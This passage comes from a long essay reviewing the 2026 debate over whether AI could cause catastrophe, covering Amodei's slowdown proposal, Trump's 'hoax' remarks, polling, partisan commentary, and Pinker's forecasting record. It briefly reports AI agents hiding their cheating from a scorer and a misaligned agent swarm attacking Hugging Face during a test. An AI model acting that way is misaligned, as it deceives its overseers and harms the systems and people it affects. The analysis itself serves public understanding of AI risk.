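Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement that nobody can check. His remark about the missing plan is better evidence, because he was describing work that he ran. It is also hard to explain as marketing. An executive might want customers to think the company's product is immensely powerful, but would hardly want them to hear that the company did not know how to control it. Stanciuc saw a trap in the exchange, since everyone seemed to believe in the risk and nobody thought they could stop alone. This is the race objection with a rival AI company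 in place of China.

Dario Amodei published his answer, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind over the previous few months. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, he thought a swarm as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

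He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much as employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
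3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Amodei was not proposing a halt. He explained that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for one, because the models of that time could not act in the world or deceive anyone very effectively. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, he thought, researchers had models worth studying, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

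This is a good answer to the charge that he had merely followed the mood, because he explained what changed and why it mattered. The forecast about the internet is weaker, because Amodei gave it as a worry and offered no calculation. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* led its summary with the shorter end of his range, "as little as six months".

Altman and Musk endorsed the call for a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) linked the call to Coxon's departure a few days earlier. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (2026), Parmy Olson criticised Amodei for not going far enough and pointed to his admission that researchers understood only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

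Donald Trump replied on Monday 14 September. He wrote that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", as quoted from the Associated Press in The Daily News' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026). He called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy". According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he also said that he was himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. Basu's Axios report, *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), took its headline from another of Trump's remarks. Basu thought that Trump had made the argument about AI safety personal.

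Vice-President Vance suspected a "Trojan Horse", according to *Trump Calls AI Extinction Warnings a "HOAX," Vance Suspects a "Trojan Horse"* (2026), an item on The Stochastic Parrot, an automated site that compares news coverage. The item is weak evidence of what he meant, but the phrase is consistent with the objection about industry interests that he had made in Paris the year before.

Trump blamed the "Radical Left" for what he called a hoax, yet The Vindicator's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ blasts data center opposition* (2026) reported that he was pushing back against Amodei, Altman and Musk, three heads of AI companies. Musk had campaigned for Trump. A hoax also requires somebody who knows that the story is false. People who believed in the danger might have been mistaken, but Coxon had just left his career over it, so he was unlikely to be part of a hoax.

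### What Americans told the pollsters

On 16 September, Politico published a poll that commentators on all sides later quoted. Public First, a London polling firm (not the American campaign network of the same name), had asked 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September to rate the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate, for the total of 63% in the headlines. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

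The word "terrified" is too strong for these figures. The largest of the three groups saw only a moderate risk, and people can think that without being frightened. The 37% who chose one of the two higher answers are a better measure of serious alarm, and that share is still remarkable. The timing may have raised it, since the interviews began the day after Amodei's essay and continued through the day of Trump's post.

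Other pollsters asked different questions and found similar attitudes. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% wanted independent safety standards for AI companies. One of the university's computer scientists noted that people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% agreed with its headline.

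The fear looked more partisan on some poll questions than on others. The table combines three results from the Politico poll with two from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Statement | Left-leaning group | Right-leaning group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico) | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
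| Would stop building AI on seeing signs that it could destroy humanity (Politico) | 66% of Democrats | 55% of Republicans | 11 |
| AI is "good enough" and development should pause (Politico) | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters | 14 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |
| AI's risks are "very serious" (YouGov) | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 |

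Most Trump voters would agree that AI poses some danger, but far fewer Republicans than Democrats would call its risks very serious. The groups differ slightly from row to row, so the gaps are only roughly comparable.

YouGov also asked its question in 2023, when 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. The partisan gap appeared because liberal concern rose by 19 points over the next three years, while conservative concern barely changed. The politicians and broadcasters who told conservatives not to worry do not seem to have reduced their concern, although they might have kept it from rising as it did among liberals.

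Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, used the same Politico poll to argue that huge majorities in both parties wanted politicians to oppose the AI industry. He relied on the question about what respondents would do if they were building AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity, and 62% said they would stop. But respondents had to assume that there were such signs. When the pollsters asked about pausing AI as it was, 48% were in favour and 31% wanted to continue. Trump voters were almost evenly split, at 44% to 40%.

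The poll also found that about half the respondents thought AI leaders who warned of extinction believed what they were saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The industry-interest objection was therefore a minority opinion, both in Trump's version ("conspiracy") and in the left's ("decoy").

### Conservatives against the warnings

Josh Hammer, a senior editor-at-large at Newsweek, argued for Trump's position in a syndicated column, *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026). He called the fear of AI a baseless moral panic like the Salem witch trials or, in his view, the lockdowns of 2020. He praised Trump for saying "hoax" when the public disagreed, and quoted Edmund Burke's remark that a representative owes voters his judgement.

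Hammer's main objection is a version of the false-alarm objection that cites panics instead of failed prophecies. The panics show that large majorities can be wrong, but he gave no reason to think this majority was. His column doesn't mention Hugging Face. He also accused Musk of "anticompetitive regulatory capture", then suggested that Harvard Business School use Amodei and Altman as a lesson in how not to sell a product. The two charges are compatible, since a company might lose customers and still gain a protective law, but the second makes it harder to see the warnings as a clever commercial plan.

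His concessions were more useful than his comparison. He accepted that chatbots should not help a teenager hurt herself and that some regulation was needed. He also expected Trump's stance to cost Republicans votes in November.

Douglas Andrews focused more on the Democrats' motives in *What's Behind the Sudden AI Shriek-Fest?* (2026), published in the conservative digest The Patriot Post. He argued that the Democrats warning of an AI apocalypse just before the midterm elections were really afraid of failing to win the House. Kamala Harris, who had said that America must remain the global leader on AI, now wanted to slow the pace. Andrews wrote that Barack Obama, Pete Buttigieg, Hakeem Jeffries and Ro Khanna were repeating the same alarm.

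This accusation resembles the industry-interest objection, except that the alleged motive is votes instead of profit. Some of the Democrats had changed their position. Khanna, for example, had signed a letter against California's AI safety bill in 2024. But a good deal had happened since then, and Harris's statement referred to the industry leaders who had called for a slowdown that weekend. Electoral advantage and new evidence could both explain a change in September 2026, so the timing alone cannot distinguish between them.

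Andrews also complained that the doomsayers were "somewhat murky" about how the machines would do it, a version of the no-evidence objection. His most important argument was the race objection. He wrote that staying ahead and slowing down have nothing in common. That isn't right, because a runner with a long enough lead can slow down and still win. He also quoted David Sacks's remark on Fox News that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", which is harder to answer. Amodei concedes this difficulty in his third step but doesn't solve it.

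Hot Air, a conservative blog, ran two pieces against the warnings. One of them, John Sexton's *The Left's Fear-Mongering Over AI Was Inevitable* (2026), linked the warnings to climate change, as Trump had done when he compared the "AI Hoax" to a "Global Warming Scam". The comparison makes the false-alarm objection a matter of party loyalty, because readers who already think Democrats exaggerated climate change have a reason to discount warnings about AI without examining either issue.

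The other was an excerpt from an article by Jordan Schachtel in American Greatness, reproduced in *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn’t Exist* (Welborn, 2026). Schachtel divided people into doomers, who believe an "unproven theory", and realists. He wrote that doomers take growing ability as a sign of growing sentience, and extrapolate from today's limited systems to future ones that deceive their operators and go rogue. This combines the no-evidence and no-mind objections. Few advocates of the argument rely on sentience, and Bostrom had explicitly set the question aside. Rogue behaviour was also no longer mere extrapolation, since OpenAI's agents had tried to hide their cheating from a scorer three months earlier. But Schachtel's realists accept that companies must test and monitor powerful AI, and even restrict it when engineers are unsure of their controls,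 so he disagrees with Amodei about less than his headline suggests.

### Andrew Day changes sides

The American Conservative, a magazine of the populist and antiwar right, was already divided. Luke Nicastro, a senior editor there, had described the disagreement among conservatives in August in *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (2026). Andrew Day, also a senior editor, wrote a short news item about Amodei's essay, *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (2026), the day the essay appeared. Two weeks later he published another article, whose title probably surprised most of his readers.

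Day (2026) begins *The Left Is Right About AI* with what he calls the embarrassing confession that he thinks Ezra Klein is right. Day had long used Klein, a liberal columnist at the New York Times, as a foil on immigration and other subjects. He saw a right-wing consensus forming that "AI doomerism" was "dumb if not dastardly", and he thought many on the right were dangerously wrong. He acknowledged that this view put him at odds with the magazine's executive director and several of its regular contributors.

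Before giving his argument, Day made the best case he could against listening to Klein. He said that Klein had defended bad left-wing ideas about campus sexual assault in 2014 and about race in 2018, and that each had become an oppressive orthodoxy within a few years. If the pattern held, academics would soon be stigmatising anyone who liked technology, activists would be burning down data centres, and Democrats would be giving sermons about AI without solving any of its problems. Day found this prospect unpleasant and likely enough, but he set it aside because it had no bearing on whether Klein's claim was true.

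The claim came from Klein's podcast. His reasoning, with Day's additions, runs like this:

1. AI agents are at home in digital systems and increasingly act there by themselves.
2. The physical world depends on those systems. Klein described infrastructure as "a layer of atoms atop code".
3. So our future depends on AI agents acting reliably.
4. They are not acting reliably now.
5. So we should take the danger seriously.

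Day called the fourth step the key one. He wrote that the idea that an agent could "go off-script" and threaten digital systems had once sounded like science fiction but was now an established fact. His leading example was the Hugging Face incident, which he dated from the spring, presumably because the agents' earlier misbehaviour had come to light by then. He also thought it indisputable that digital systems were now so entangled with one another and with everyday life that any threat to them mattered. He said that risks of this kind had made him very worried "in recent months".

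Much of the appeal of Day's argument is its modesty. It rests only on an incident that had happened and the observation that hospitals, banks and power stations run on software. A conservative who thought Yudkowsky absurd could accept every step, because none depends on superintelligence, an intelligence explosion or a theory of machines' goals.

Klein's five steps support the second premise of the catastrophe argument, that makers cannot reliably choose a system's goals. They give a reason to expect serious accidents, but do not show that such accidents could kill or permanently disempower everyone. Someone who accepted the five steps could support strict rules on agents and still think Hubinger's 10% estimate is far too high.

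Andrews and Sexton took the left's enthusiasm as a reason to doubt the danger. Day shared their distrust, and described his distrust of Klein with relish, but he treated it as evidence about what the left would do with the issue, not about AI. His article is one of the few in this debate in which a writer changes sides against his political allies and names the event that persuaded him. He was only one editor, and his magazine tolerated the disagreement, but his case shows that the incident could persuade someone who had strong partisan reasons to ignore it.

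### The left and the centre

Other liberals shared Klein's worry. In *Taming the AI Monster*, published in the centre-left Washington Monthly, David Atkins (2026) called for collective action to ensure that companies developed AI cautiously and for everyone's benefit. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) accepted that AI posed major threats, including mass unemployment and risks to security, and argued that managing them would require challenging the industry's concentrated power. Jacobin had made much the same argument about California's bill two years earlier.

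The sharpest scepticism also came from this side. In October, Philip Ball wrote in the British magazine Prospect, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that the AI industry itself had imposed the story of extinction. He thought it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had set off a panic, since Bostrom had made the same claims in 2014, and Yudkowsky and Soares had made them in a 2025 book. Yet journalists hardly asked where the claims came from, because they assumed that the people building the technology must know best. The presenter of the BBC's Newsnight could only reply "Wow. Oh my god" when Geoffrey Hinton said that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

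Ball's complaint about the interview is fair, because an estimate of that size should prompt a question about how anyone arrived at it. Hinton would presumably have had an answer. Ball's wider theory is that Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of brilliant men making machines beyond ordinary understanding, and that the public had been groomed to believe it. This is a subtler form of the industry-interest objection than Matteo Wong's in 2023, because Ball allows that the companies now seem to believe the myth themselves. But if they do, he can't accuse them of insincerity and needs to show that the belief is false. He argued that the real counter-argument concerned the framing and not the probabilities. However, the danger can be real even if the framing is self-serving, and Bostrom framed it as a philosopher at Oxford, not as someone in the industry. Ball is right that the claims were old, but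 some of the evidence for them had appeared only three months earlier.

*The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* (Nicholas Grossman, 2026), published in the online magazine Liberal Currents, said that a small group with a "certainty and devotion resembling religion" dominated the industry's idea of safety, and that part of the group's culture looked like a sex cult. This repeats the sect objection and adds gossip that has no bearing on whether AI systems can be controlled. Grossman also confused Coxon with Hubinger, attributing the 10% estimate to the researcher who had resigned.

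Grossman's version of the distraction objection was much stronger than those of 2023 because his examples were worse. He wrote that the American military had relied too heavily on AI in choosing targets in Iran and had bombed a primary school, killing more than a hundred children. Israeli officers had described feeling absolved when a machine picked the target. An insurer had allegedly used a model with a massive error rate to deny claims. He argued that in many of these cases the trouble came from people overrating what AI could do, and that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages that mistake. He conceded that existential risk "deserves some attention". His examples and Day's are less at odds than he implied, since an unreliable agent and an unreliable targeting system are both reasons to make companies prove that their products work before anyone depends on them.

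Hammer and Ball probably agree about little else, but both thought that self-interested technologists had frightened a credulous public. As a remedy, Hammer wanted the government to resist pressure for sweeping rules, while Ball wanted the public to stop letting the industry set the terms of debate. The objection that warnings about AI served the industry's interests had been common on the left in 2023, but by 2026 it was no longer associated with any one group.

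### From the accord to December

Trump softened his position faster than the columnists who supported him. On 29 September, fifteen days after the "hoax" post, he and the AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which consisted of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" had become the administration's name for all AI, which is why Schachtel used it.) In early November, Reuters quoted Trump saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". On 3 December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

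Trump never withdrew the word "hoax", and the guardrails he meant may have been against hackers rather than rogue machines. Even so, a need for guardrails implies that some danger exists. By November he was relying on the race objection, which is that even if there is a danger, preventing it would mean giving up too much.

The midterm elections on 3 November did not settle which side the public had taken. Hammer had expected the issue to hurt Republicans, and said the Ohio senator Jon Husted might lose his seat over data centres. But he thought it could also hurt Cait Conley, a Democrat in a close New York district, so his forecast was more about local anger at data centres than about extinction. Wilkins had argued that politicians in both parties were afraid of the industry, which had paid to defeat candidates who wanted regulation.

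The effect of the campaign money is hard to judge for the same reason. The Democrats backed by the Public First campaign network did much better than the Republicans it backed. A general swing to the Democrats would produce that gap, and YouGov was already reporting a Democratic edge in late August, before Coxon resigned. The network's supporters could take its Democrats' success as proof that voters rewarded candidates who favoured AI safety, but in that case its Republicans should not have done so much worse. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare the network's candidates with similar ones who had received no help.

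Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the size of the risk depended on how companies built AI and how governments regulated it, and was not fixed like the odds on a roll of dice. He still thought that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

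Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario that Vance had read, responded the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026). He welcomed the essay but thought it promised too much. He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown at home would not be enough. He said the United States should pause as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that it was serious, and try hard to negotiate a joint pause. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

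Lifland and Sacks both started from the fact that China was close behind. Sacks concluded that America could not risk slowing down, while Lifland thought the agreement had to include China. They disagreed about whether anyone could verify such an agreement, which columnists wrote very little about that autumn.

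## Writers whose views can be followed for years

Most of the columnists who argued about AI in September 2026 had written too little about it before for anyone to tell whether they had changed their minds. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, is an exception. He has published doubts about the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe since at least 2015, and he has repeated some of them almost word for word.

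### Pinker's record, 2015 to 2023

Pinker's objection that people project human psychology onto AI has hardly changed. In a short essay for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he wrote that frightening stories about AI "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Like Yann LeCun, he attributed the wish to dominate to evolution, which machines have not gone through. He made the point more memorably in his 2018 book "Enlightenment Now", in a passage that Popular Science adapted as *We're told to fear robots*. He wrote that fearing clever machines will enslave us is like fearing that jets will swoop down and seize our cattle because they fly better than eagles.

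Pinker has been just as consistent in arguing that there are limits to what an AI could do. He thinks intelligence is a collection of "gadgets", each good at some problems and useless at others, and that a system can learn about the world only by dealing with it one subject at a time. He also argues that even a machine that wanted power would need people to build its chips and run its power stations. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his 2019 essay for the book "Possible Minds", he added that a society with free institutions can correct its technology as it goes along.

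Pinker also called the stories about badly worded wishes "self-refuting". He argued that they assume people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to put it in charge untested, and that a machine able to rewire brains couldn't understand a request. Language models have since supported his point about requests, because they usually understand what people mean. But Russell's reply to Rodney Brooks applies here too: a system can understand what people want without pursuing it. OpenAI's agents later undermined Pinker's point about testing by attacking Hugging Face during a test.

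In 2015 Pinker asked why an AI system would ever want to disable its safeguards, and took the question to be about a lust for power. The usual answer is that a system can't finish its task if somebody switches it off. Pinker didn't consider that answer in the 2018 passage or in his 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. An admirer of Pinker's books, commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* on the Alignment Forum, was "surprised and saddened" that Pinker had argued about AI for so long without seeming to know it.

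Pinker has made many other testable statements. Some were forecasts. Others described AI at the time, and he offered these descriptions as reasons for calm.

| Year | Statement | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Progress is "hype-defyingly slow", leaving plenty of time to correct mistakes | Wrong about the pace |
| 2018 | As far as he knew, nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence | Wrong at the time; DeepMind's founders had set out to do so in 2010 |
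| 2018 | Driving is an easier problem for engineers than unloading a dishwasher | Right so far; driverless taxis came first |
| 2018, 2019 | No program has made a move towards taking over the lab | True then; less comforting since July 2026 |
| 2019 | AI is "nowhere near" general intelligence and succeeds only where it needs no stepwise or abstract reasoning | Roughly fair in 2019; the part about reasoning is long out of date |
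| 2022 | He doubts that larger models will avoid the blunders of smaller ones | Wrong about the blunders in dispute |
| 2022 | Making scientists a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster | Still open |
| 2023 | He doubts that ChatGPT will improve exponentially | Wrong by at least one common measure, the length of task a model can finish |

Pinker expressed his 2023 doubt in a Harvard interview, *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* He was otherwise impressed by the chatbot, calling it an "alien intelligence" capable of astonishing feats.

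The 2022 exchange best shows how Pinker's forecasts relate to his theory. Aaronson (2022) published it on his own blog that June as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Pinker called the idea of general intelligence "meaningless". He argued that intelligence is using information to reach a goal in some environment, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Aaronson asked him to imagine a program that said whatever Einstein would have said, a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours. Aaronson argued that anyone would call such a program superintelligent, so the remaining question was whether engineers could build it.

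Pinker gave three answers. The first was that Einstein was not a genius on other subjects, and thought that only a world government could save mankind. The second was that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching a thousand times faster barely helps. The third was that science has to wait for particle accelerators and clinical trials. Aaronson replied to the second that they had already assumed a program as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts. That reply is sound, but it doesn't answer the third point, which Aaronson had more or less granted by saying that his artificial Einstein would have to wait an "excruciatingly long" time for experimental results.

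Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Pinker had said that progress depends on the quality of a search as well as its speed, and this search was evidently very good. But the proof doesn't settle the question, because mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments such as clinical trials.

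In 2022 Pinker admitted that large neural networks had refuted his own intuitions about what such systems could do. He added that even if later models stopped making silly mistakes, this would not show that they were approaching general intelligence. Because he said so in advance, he was not making an excuse, but it does mean that his forecasts could fail repeatedly without counting against his theory.

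### The quarrel with Scott Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had called people like him "paranoid and preposterous" enough. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, comparing himself to a duellist who fires into the ground. He wrote that public debates reward put-downs and are no way to find the truth. He praised Alexander warmly and apologised for any offence, but stood by the word "preposterous" for most of the AI catastrophe scenarios and said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

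In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth, but said he had wanted one so he could read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and ask "*Really?*" after each sentence. The letter is angry and often funny, and its best passage is about Pinker's forecasts.

Alexander argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass humans. He accepts that the improvement will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good reason to think it will do so just below the human level. In 2022 Gary Marcus pointed out that language models could not add one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to manage it, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could do the sum, and by the autumn of 2026 an internal OpenAI model had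 solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-open question about the equations for moving fluids.

He then turned to Pinker's own subject, psychology, which has found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern called *g*. Alexander cited similar findings in rats, primates and birds. Language models show the pattern too, and the ones that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and forecast politics best. In 2022 Pinker had compared *g* to horsepower, which is a real quantity but doesn't explain how a car moves. The comparison is correct but doesn't help his argument much, because a car with more horsepower can still go faster.

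Alexander overstates Pinker's skepticism when he writes that at each stage Pinker seemed to find it implausible that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. Pinker wrote in 2018 that the programs would "surely get better", and in 2022 he expected "better and better gadgets". He was wrong to think that the improvement would stay narrow and that certain kinds of blunder would persist, and this was a serious mistake because much of his reassurance depended on it.

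A line from GPT-3 to GPT-9 is a good reply to Pinker's claim that intelligence can't be compared or increased, but it doesn't answer the rest of what he said. A more intelligent system might still have to wait for experiments, and it might have no wish to harm anyone. Alexander needs the second and third premises of the catastrophe argument as well as the first, and Pinker's poor forecasts were nearly all about the first.

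Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It opens with "AI 2027", the scenario that Alexander helped to write, in which an AI system kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three, and that the scenario's most likely year was then about six weeks away. The second point is a little unfair, because the passage he quotes dates the killing to the middle of 2030, and 2027 was the year the scenario's authors thought AI was most likely to reach superhuman ability. Pinker does mention that their median dates were later.

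His complaint about the odds is stronger. Hollis Robbins's *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026) reports that he called such estimates "moods with decimal points". The piece is a satire in Rand's voice, so it is a rough guide to either man's argument, but it shows that both think AI is dangerous and want regulation. They disagree about whether AI's need for human-made chips and electricity protects us. Pinker thinks it does, while Alexander expects people to hand over control voluntarily. Robbins's Rand puts Pinker ahead, two and a half points to one, and tells both men they have wasted their readers' time.

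The dispute about dependence is more useful than the one about the word "intelligence", because people can see what companies hand over to AI. Pinker said in 2015 that humans would be "wielding the screwdriver at every stage". But the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran a message board for days, and nobody stopped them in time.

### Writers who moved

Aaronson thought Pinker's 2022 position too sceptical, but he had once been a much firmer sceptic himself. New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) quotes his admission that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had thought it "one of the stupidest theses I'd ever heard" that human-level AI would arrive when computers became fast enough, because someone would still have to work out how to use the speed, which might take centuries. In the debate with Pinker, he compared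 attitudes to AI with attitudes to Covid in February and March 2020, and said he was trying to stay at about 26 February. He was about to spend a year working on safety at OpenAI.

By 2025 he was recommending Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a blog post with the same title, he wrote that the pair had foreseen more than he had, and that "the least I can do is update". This is an honest and fairly good reason. Yudkowsky was right about how far AI would advance, but that is only modest evidence that he is right about what advanced AI will do.

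Douglas Hofstadter's change was more emotional. In The Economist in June 2022, he called GPT-3's answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning the program had no idea that it had no idea. That same month, Aaronson reported that Hofstadter was terrified of what such systems would become. A year later, Hofstadter told David Brooks of the New York Times that ChatGPT was "scaring the daylights out of me". He had long believed that thinking requires a system that loops back on itself, and he was shaken that a network that mostly passes signals in one direction could do so much. He mainly feared that machines would eclipse people and make human minds look slight. This fear is close to the catastrophe argument but doesn't require a machine to attack anyone.

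Ezra Klein's view changed more gradually. In February 2023 he complained in the New York Times that people were "so stuck on asking what the technology can do" that they forgot to ask who would control it, which is close to the distraction objection. The following month he reported a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similar, and wrote that he found this hard to fathom. By September 2026 he was making the argument about unreliable agents and vulnerable infrastructure that persuaded Andrew Day. Klein based it on what the agents had done, so he didn't have to accept anyone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

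Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, is easier to check than Klein or Hofstadter because he gives years. He has changed his mind in both directions, mainly about dates. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) expected AI that could automate most mental work by 2040 or much sooner, if making models larger kept working. In June 2025 he wrote that such AI was not imminent, because the models could not learn on the job as a new employee does. In November 2026, in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics.

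Matthew Yglesias accepted the argument years before he endorsed the book in 2025, but he rejected its urgency. In 2022 he defended "Terminator" as a decent introduction to the problem, and three years later he still doubted that superintelligence was close.

Some people became less worried. Richard Hanania, then a commentator on the political right, had written an article arguing that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, he says that conversations with Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson "shifted my views quite a bit". He explains that he happened to know two of the cleverest opponents of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe before he began looking into it. If he had known Yudkowsky and Soares instead, he might have become more worried.

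In *Against Doom and Pause AI*, segyges quotes an essay in which an AI researcher gave a more technical reason. Over six months, the researcher had come to think that aligning systems like current language models was "actually fairly straightforward" and that ordinary research might well achieve it within ten years. This judgement concerns current systems, and the agents of July 2026 are some evidence against it.

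Marcus has taken different sides in several arguments, but his views have changed little. He signed the pause letter in 2023, and in 2025 he advised readers of Yudkowsky and Soares neither to panic nor to dismiss them. When Jacob Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complained of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". His tone was harsher than the year before, but he was rejecting the five-year timeline. He also defended Coxon against people who had lied about Coxon's career, and thought some of what Coxon said was true.

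### Defending a failed forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what experts do when events prove them wrong. For "Expert Political Judgment" (2005) he collected forecasts from 284 specialists over about two decades, then questioned many of those who had missed. They seldom said simply that they had been mistaken. Tetlock sorted their answers into seven defences:

1. The forecast depended on a condition that was never met.
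2. Something from outside, which no one could have foreseen, interfered.
3. It nearly happened.
4. It hasn't happened yet, but it will ("right, but early").
5. Politics is too unpredictable for a miss to mean much.
6. It was the right mistake to make, because the opposite mistake would have been worse.
7. Unlikely things sometimes happen.

Any of these defences can be true. Somebody who predicted that Canada would break up could fairly point out that Quebec's vote to leave in 1995 failed by about one percentage point. Tetlock complained that experts used the defences selectively, because those whose forecasts came true rarely volunteered that they had nearly been wrong.

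People who warn of an AI catastrophe can most naturally defend a missed date by saying they were right, but early. The "AI 2027" forecasters moved their dates several years later in late 2025, when progress looked slower than in their scenario. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that on 10 November they again expected an AI researcher of superhuman ability in 2027 "on our current path". They moved their dates in both directions as the evidence changed, whereas someone who only ever postpones is probably protecting a belief. The phrase "on our current path" would still let them use Tetlock's first defence if governments slow AI development.

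Yudkowsky's early record is worse. Ben Garfinkel collected some of it in a 2022 essay, "On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates". Around 1999, when Yudkowsky was about twenty, he expected nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) to arrive by 2010 and probably to destroy humanity. He gave one estimate as "nanowar, before 2015". He disowned all these predictions instead of using any of Tetlock's defences, telling readers to treat his writing from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky.

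That is better than claiming to have been early, and few people would want to answer for what they wrote at twenty. But the episode is still relevant because Yudkowsky gave up the technology and the date while still expecting a new technology to kill everyone by default. He later kept his conclusion again when AI turned out to be trained instead of programmed by hand. He has also had successes. In 2021 he gave about twice the probability that the AI researcher Paul Christiano did to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did.

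People who warn of disasters can always use the sixth defence, that they made the right mistake, because a false alarm does less harm than extinction. Huw Price's rule about space shuttles is a respectable version of this defence. Pinker's 2019 essay gives the standard answer, that false alarms do harm too. He thought panic about suitcase nuclear bombs and home-made bioweapons had pushed governments into collecting telephone records, to little effect.

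Pinker's position in 2022 is harder to place on the list. He forecast that the blunders would continue, but said in the same paragraph that his main claim did not depend on it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint about people who fear a catastrophe in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They say that these people's stories can't be proved wrong and that there is "no standard argument to respond to". Both complaints are partly fair. A sceptic who thinks general intelligence is a meaningless concept can't easily say what a model would have to do to change his mind. Good behaviour also does little to reassure someone who expects a dangerous system to behave well until it is too late.

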